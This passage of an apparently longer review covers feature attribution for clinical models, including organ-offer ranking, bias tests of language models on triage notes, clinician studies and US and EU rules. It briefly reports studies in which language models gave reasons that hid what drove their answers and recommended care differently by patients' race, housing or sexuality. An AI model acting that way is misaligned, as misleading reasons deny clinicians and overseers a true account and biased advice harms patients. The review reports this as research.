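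| Order of offers, all kidneys | Average refusals |
|---|---|
| Historical order | 4.27 |
| Random order (approximate) | 2.1 |
| Number of riskier kidneys the centre accepted in the past two years | 1.42 |
| Model | 1.15 |

The paper doesn't include the figure for random order. In its worked example, the historical order puts the centre that accepted last. If the other lists end the same way, shuffling them would put that centre halfway down on average and cut the refusals by half.

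Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from how the researchers measured it. Most of the rest comes from a single count of what each centre has accepted before, which requires neither a model nor a SHAP chart. In a filtered dataset, the count reduced refusals of kidneys with a high risk of failure from 0.46 to 0.12, and the model reduced them to 0.05.

In the SHAP chart for these riskier kidneys, the top feature is instead how long the kidney has been outside the body, with longer times lowering the predicted chance of acceptance. But when a coordinator compares centres for one kidney at one moment, that time is the same for all of them. It can explain why every centre has a low predicted chance, but not why one centre ranks above another, unless the model has learned that some centres tolerate delay better. The ranking depends mainly on the centres' past behaviour, as Berry and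 colleagues' charts for individual kidneys also show.

Ranking centres this way could become self-fulfilling. A centre that has rarely accepted risky kidneys would get fewer offers and so fewer chances to change its record. Berry and colleagues recognise this and suggest updating the model regularly and using it only for kidneys that are hard to place. The inputs they list describe donors and centres, not individual patients, so a patient who missed out because their centre ranked low would find no explanation in their own record.

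It is also uncertain whether more kidneys would be used in practice. An American project in 2019 and 2020 offered hard-to-place kidneys to centres with a history of accepting similar ones, but the acceptance rate did not rise significantly.

### Why surgeons refuse an organ

Predicting that an organ offer will be refused is easier than finding out why. In *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making*, Qin, Imrie and colleagues (2021) used 190,525 American liver offers to compare an ordinary neural network, explained afterwards with LIME, with their own model, iTransplant. In iTransplant, a network chooses weights for each patient, and the weighted sum of 20 readable criteria, such as the donor's age, gives the predicted chance of acceptance.

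One test of the explanations changed one input at a time for 200 organ offers and checked whether the prediction moved in the direction the explanation implied. LIME's explanations of the neural network were right 46.8% of the time, about as often as guessing, and its explanations of another model were right 41.7% of the time. The weights in iTransplant were right 85.0% of the time. They can still be wrong because changing a patient's data can also change the weights.

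LIME might have done better with settings suited to such small changes, but a surgeon who used these explanations to work out what would make an offer acceptable would have been misled about half the time. The readable model ranked accepted offers above refused ones 89.5% of the time, which nearly matched the neural network's 89.9%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary logistic regression.

Qin and colleagues then trained iTransplant separately on data from two transplant centres with similar acceptance rates. For the same patients, the two versions' average predicted chances of acceptance differed by only 0.005, but their predictions for individual patients differed by 0.11 on average. For one very ill 38-year-old offered a liver from a 53-year-old donor, the first centre's version predicted a 72% chance of acceptance and the second's predicted 21%.

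The researchers then varied the donor's age. The second version's prediction fell steadily as the age rose, while the first version's barely changed until the donor was over 30. A global chart for each centre could easily have hidden this difference. This result only compares two models, since the second centre never had to decide about this patient.

Surgeons also record their reasons for refusing an organ, and *Causal Explanation-Guided Learning for Organ Allocation* (Marchese, Berrevoets and Verboven, 2025) uses those reasons as training data. If a surgeon refuses a liver because the donor was too old, the reason implies that a younger donor would have made acceptance more likely, but not how much younger the donor would need to be. The paper's model, ClexNet, therefore learns only the direction of the effect. An ordinary model learns from the refusal alone and has to infer which of the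 donor's characteristics mattered.

ClexNet predicted acceptance better than existing models on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Those tests can't show whether surgeons' recorded reasons are their real ones. A busy surgeon might pick the first plausible reason on the list, and the model would learn from it. Agreement between ClexNet's attributions and surgeons' reasons would be weak evidence that either is right, because the training favors agreement.

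### Language models that read triage notes

A language model can read a whole triage note, which may mention the patient's race, income or housing anywhere. The most direct way to test whether these details affect the recommendation is to change only the words that describe them and run the model again.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, one with no description of the patient's group and 31 with different descriptions. Nine language models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

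When the medical details were the same, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

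Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so these figures may not apply to the model a hospital uses. The hospital can repeat the test on its own notes. Because a language model may give different answers to the same note, the hospital should run each version of a note several times and check that the swap changes the answers more than rerunning the same version does.

A difference between versions can be justified. For example, it may be sensible to keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight when someone with a home and a carer could leave. Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements as well as with the answers for the version that had no description, which helps to separate justified differences from unjustified ones. A group that the model marks as urgent more often may get beds sooner, or may get invasive treatment it doesn't need.

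If "homeless" raises the chance of a psychiatric referral more when the note also contains "confused", word-level Shapley values divide that joint effect between the two words, as they did for fever and cough. The swap instead shows the full effect of the description on this patient's referral.

The swap can also leave other clues in the note. If the note mentions a night shelter, the model may still treat the patient as homeless after someone deletes the word "homeless". Names, postcodes and requests for an interpreter can also reveal a patient's group. Word-level attributions can help find such clues, especially ones that nobody thought to change, and further swaps can then test them.

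Asking the model for its reasons is the easiest of the three methods but gives the least reliable evidence. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

A hospital can check for the same problem by comparing the reasons the model gives for both versions of a note. Suppose the model refers the patient described as homeless to a psychiatrist, citing confusion, but doesn't refer the otherwise identical patient. If this happens consistently, confusion can't be the whole reason for the referral.

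## Reporting attributions to clinicians and regulators

An attribution usually reaches a clinician as a bar chart or heatmap beside a prediction, and a regulator as part of the model's documentation. The clinician has a minute or two to decide about one patient, while the regulator has time to ask how the developer calculated the numbers. Most of the research concerns clinicians, and so far it gives little evidence that attributions improve their decisions.

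### Does the explanation add anything to the advice?

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) presents Prescience, a tree ensemble that warns of low blood oxygen. For one patient, the display showed odds 2.4 times the usual level and split this into factors of 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else. These factors multiply to 2.4 because contributions that add in log-odds multiply in odds.

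Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk of low oxygen, with Prescience's help in about half the cases. When predicting the next five minutes, they ranked a case with the event above one without it 66% of the time unaided and 78% of the time with help. For predictions made at the start of an operation, the figures were 60% and 76%. Prescience always showed its risk estimate together with an explanation, so the estimate alone could have produced the whole gain. Prescience by itself scored 81% and 83%, so on average the anaesthetists would have done better by copying its estimates.

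Four later studies included the missing comparison:

- Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician was due to see predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one. Roughly half, chosen at random, also got image-based explanations.
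- Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had scored each drug 0, 0.5 or 1. The advice was simulated, and one type of explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to it.
- He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients, with explanations based on an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs.
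- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of training images, so they were not pure feature attributions.

| Study | Measure | No advice | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
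|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, ordinary model | Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour, biased model | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Jacobs, right advice | Expert score, 0 to 1 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.397 |
| Jacobs, wrong advice | Expert score, 0 to 1 | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.262 |
| He | Error in insulin units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Nicolson | Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |

None of the four studies reported a statistically significant difference between the last two columns. The two smallest could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the clinicians in He and colleagues' study saw the same patients again at each stage, at least a week apart, so part of their improvement may have come from practice.

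The rows for bad advice matter most for safety, because developers often present explanations as a way for clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased model, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 points. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations might have restored more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced it further.

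Those explanations clearly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the clinicians hadn't known that a model could be systematically biased, which may be one reason they didn't react.

In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw wrong advice with a list of contributing facts scored significantly lower than they did unaided, but not significantly lower than with wrong advice alone. The study therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that the explanation made it worse. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

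The study closest to the allocation of intensive care is *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023). They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Compared with what doctors prescribed unaided, a model's suggested dose shifted the fluid prescription by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml when the suggestion came with a list of the most important inputs. The drug dose moved by the same amount with or without the list.

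The suggestion alone may have already moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go. Several doctors also said the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible. Since nobody knows the correct dose for such patients, we can't tell from the study whether any of these shifts was an improvement.

Decision support can also change how much care clinicians order. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians recommended a confirmatory test for an average of 51% of patients without the infection when the tool showed feature contributions. The figure was 45% when the tool showed the model's performance instead, and 30% when clinicians used the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist. The difference between 51% and 45% was not significant, so the attributions themselves may not have caused the extra testing. A hospital that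 wants to save beds or tests should count how many its staff order before and after it introduces a display of attributions.

Some results are more encouraging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with local, feature-based explanations than with global ones based on typical examples. This is a reason to prefer local explanations, though it doesn't show that either kind is better than none. The same paper cites evidence that less experienced clinicians gain most. This was also true in a study by He and colleagues, where junior doctors set significantly more accurate doses with advice and explanations than unaided, and senior doctors barely changed.

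### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Many studies ask clinicians whether they like or trust an explanation, which is easier than measuring their decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, partly because the results matched what they expected. One admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Agreement with expectations is a poor test, since a chart that always put the textbook risk factors first would pass it. The participants' practical requests, such as clearer units and the normal range beside each value, are more useful.

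*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two alternatives for a model that sends COVID-19 patients home or to hospital, and collected ten clinicians' preferences. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5 on average. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

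Whether doctors follow a model's advice is a stronger measure than whether they like it, but doctors who follow it can still be wrong. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur et al., 2025) tested 63 doctors on decisions about ordering blood before surgery. The outcome was the weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor ignores the model's figure and 1 if the doctor adopts it. It averaged 0.50 when doctors saw only the model's result, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when a clinical explanation accompanied the chart. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order.

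A SHAP chart with an explanation in clinical language persuaded doctors more than a chart alone. The added persuasion is good if the advice is right but harmful if it is wrong, and weight of advice can't distinguish the two cases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was correct.

Nicolson and colleagues used a better measure, which counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician followed a model estimate that was closer to the truth than the clinician's own, or disregarded one that was further away. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, which is not a significant change. Individual clinicians varied widely. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%.

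The evidence conflicts on whether clinicians can tell if an explanation is helping them, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the people who found the explanations helpful were the ones whose estimates improved. But Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the advice.

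Confidence is an even weaker guide. In the study by He and colleagues, clinicians rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 unaided, 7.8 with the advice, and 8.5 with both the advice and an explanation. In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the contributions between inputs. The benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors.

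The genuine explanations in that study raise a different concern, because the software that produces them penalizes contributions that conflict with medical knowledge. It otherwise fits a linear model to altered cases, much as KernelSHAP does. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. Without the penalty, the explanation gave this combination a negative effect on the next dose, which makes no medical sense, and adding the penalty made the effect positive.

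With such changes, the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the penalty changed only the explanation, not the recommended dose. If the model was lowering the dose for a bad reason, the penalty hid a fault that the original explanation had revealed. An auditor should ask whether anyone has adjusted the attributions to look medically sensible and, if so, should see the unadjusted ones.

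### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against explaining individual predictions to clinicians in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not which features in those parts mattered. People tend to assume they were the features they would have used themselves. If the highlighted area covers a patch of lung, a radiologist may assume that the network responded to the shadow of pneumonia, when it may have responded to something else in the same place.

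The explanation is also a calculation that can go wrong, and a clinician at the bedside has no way to check it. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore put more weight on testing the model thoroughly, both where it was developed and elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The three authors still consider explanation methods useful for describing a model's general behaviour and for helping developers and auditors look for faults.

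One reply is that a trial can show that a model improves care on average, but can't explain why a particular patient's score was too low for a bed. Testing can also miss faults. A network that relies on a shortcut present at every hospital, such as a chest tube, can pass external tests, but an attribution might still highlight the tube.

Poor explanations or a lack of clinician training may also account for these results, and Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than images. But their study is evidence that more faithful explanations would not be enough. The explanations revealed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, and clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

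An explanation can also point to something the clinician can change. In one operation, Prescience's predicted risk jumped, and the explanation attributed the jump to a drop in the volume of each breath, which an anaesthetist can act on within seconds. The attribution alone couldn't establish that shallow breathing lowers blood oxygen, but there is good independent reason to believe it does.

Ghassemi and colleagues seem right about the bedside. No study here shows that clinicians reliably use attributions to catch a model's errors, so a hospital shouldn't count attributions as a safeguard. The case for giving attributions to auditors is stronger, because an auditor can rerun the model to test what they suggest. Patients who contest a decision also have a claim to them, if someone has tested them first. The evidence could still change, because most of these experiments used written cases or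 recordings rather than live care. Few hospitals could run a live trial now. In anaesthesia, for example, prediction models "remain largely unadopted at the bedside" (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*).

### What to record

An attribution that nobody can reproduce is of little use in a dispute. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that covers the question, the method and the evidence. No standards body has adopted it, but it covers most of the choices that change the attribution values.

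The table applies it to a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will deteriorate on a ward. The unit admits anyone with a predicted risk of 45% or above, and it refused this patient, whose predicted risk was 35%.

| Checklist item | Entry in the sample report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Bed model 3.2, an XGBoost ensemble trained on admissions from 2021 to 2024. Log-odds of deterioration within 24 hours, for one patient, scored at 14:10 on 3 March |
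| 2. Inputs and display | 38 inputs. Creatinine and urea added together as "kidney markers". Signs kept, no rescaling |
| 3. Reference | 500 patients who only just qualified (risk of 45% to 50%), average log-odds −0.1 |
| 4. Filling rule | Marginal: absent inputs take the values of reference patients |
| 5. Calculation | TreeSHAP, with the software version and all settings saved, including `model_output="raw"` and `feature_perturbation="interventional"` |
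| 6. Guarantees | Attributions sum to the patient's log-odds minus the reference average. Inputs the model never uses get zero. No guarantee about what happens if an input changes |
| 7. Approximation | Exact for these 500 patients. With ten other samples of 500, no attribution moved by more than 0.03 |
| 8. Sanity check | After retraining on shuffled outcomes, attributions had a correlation of 0.04 with the originals |
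| 9. Faithfulness and stability | For small changes to inputs in 200 patients, the attribution's sign predicted the direction of the new score 93% of the time. Typical measurement errors in lactate moved its attribution by less than 0.1 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Creatinine and urea swapped order in 11 of 25 retrained models, so only their total is reliable. Lactate is missing for 30% of patients |

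The result itself is short:

| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Lactate | −0.6 |
| Kidney markers | −0.2 |
| Age | +0.2 |
| The other 34 inputs | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.5 |

Adding −0.5 to the reference average of −0.1 gives −0.6, which is a risk of 35%.

In their example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, Sarpong and Commey fill in the seventh item as "exact computation; no sampling error". But they use 1,000 reference samples, so the calculation is exact only for those samples, and another 1,000 could give slightly different numbers. Repeating the calculation, as in the sample report, shows how much the choice of samples matters. To satisfy the eighth item, they compare the attributions with those "under random weights". A tree ensemble has no network weights to randomise, so a developer should state what they scrambled instead, such as the training outcomes.

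The ninth item on the checklist is at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The suggested stability measures mainly track how much an attribution changes when the inputs change slightly. They don't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining, so the sample report gives that separately under known weaknesses. Caraker and colleagues recommend a standard disclosure of this kind in a model's documentation.

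The checklist covers attributions in general, so it leaves out the allocation rule. The record of a bed or organ allocation also needs the cut-off or ranking rule in force, the number of beds or organs available, the other candidates' scores and any human override. The hospital should also keep a working copy of the model so that it can re-score cases.

For this patient, the most useful result to report comes from re-scoring with changed inputs. If lactate had been 3.4 mmol/L (the reference patients' average) instead of 2.1, the predicted risk would have been 48%, high enough for a bed. Changing both kidney markers to their reference averages would have raised the risk to only 40%.

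A summary for a clinician or patient doesn't need the checklist. It could read: "The model estimated a 35% risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours. The unit admits patients at 45%. The main difference from patients who only just qualified was a lower lactate (2.1, where 2 or less is usually normal). A repeat result of 3.4 would have changed the recommendation. The consultant reviewed the case and agreed not to admit the patient." This gives the values and the cut-off instead of the attributions, which few readers could interpret.

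### What American rules ask for

The main American rules on clinical decision tools call for information about the model. Feature attribution can help supply some of that information, but none of the rules requires attribution.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

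The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For the last one, the agency looks for a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, underlying logic or method, development data and validation results. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, such as missing or unexpected values. The guidance is not binding, and a developer can meet the condition in other ways.

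A SHAP chart could form part of that account, but it would be weak support for the exemption by itself because it leaves out the development data and validation results. A network that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition however good its explanations are. Many tools for allocating intensive-care beds could also be ruled out, because a professional making an urgent decision may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

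Civil-rights law applies to the hospital rather than the developer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule (45 CFR 92.210) explicitly extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

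A complete list of inputs is enough for the first step. It must include inputs with tiny attributions, so a chart of the top ten is insufficient. Attribution is more useful in the second step, where comparing attributions across groups can show which inputs widen the gap between the groups' scores. The duty to identify tools covers inputs that *measure* a protected characteristic, so it may not cover a postcode that acts as a proxy for race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a tool that uses such a postcode.

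A third rule, a 2024 regulation from the federal office for health information technology (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)), covers developers of certified health-record software. If they supply a predictive tool with the software, they must give users a set of facts called source attributes. These include the tool's intended use, its output, its training data, its test results, and whether it uses characteristics such as race, language, sex or date of birth as inputs. The rule does not require developers to disclose how much each input contributes.

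In December 2025, the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital should check which version of the rule is in force before relying on it. It is safer to demand the same information in the purchase contract, along with the right to query the model, which the rule never guaranteed.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the hospital using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

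That last item comes closest to attribution, but it doesn't name a method. A provider could meet it with a readable scoring formula, a tool for re-scoring patients or a SHAP chart. If the provider supplies attributions, the instructions should state the reference and the filling rule.

Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires providers to disclose unstable rankings as a "known and foreseeable circumstance". That point concerns circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Two models can rank creatinine and urea differently and be equally accurate, so the duty may not apply. Point (iii), which covers circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, fits better when someone relies on the ranking, for example to check a model for discrimination. This is an interpretation and does not bind any court.

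Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. The right therefore covers a model that sorts patients in an emergency department, but it may not cover one that ranks candidates for a donor organ. Software can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 13 then applies, but Article 86 applies only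 if the software is also listed in Annex III.

The dates on which these articles apply are less settled than their wording. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Articles 13 and 86 to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, and Article 13 to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for devices. The proposal covered the chapter containing Article 13. Article 86 is in another chapter but relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. A hospital should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than a summary.

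Article 86 doesn't require attribution either, and an attribution alone might not satisfy it. An attribution for the score wouldn't show that a doctor overrode the model or that a higher-priority patient took the last bed, though either would be a main element of the decision.
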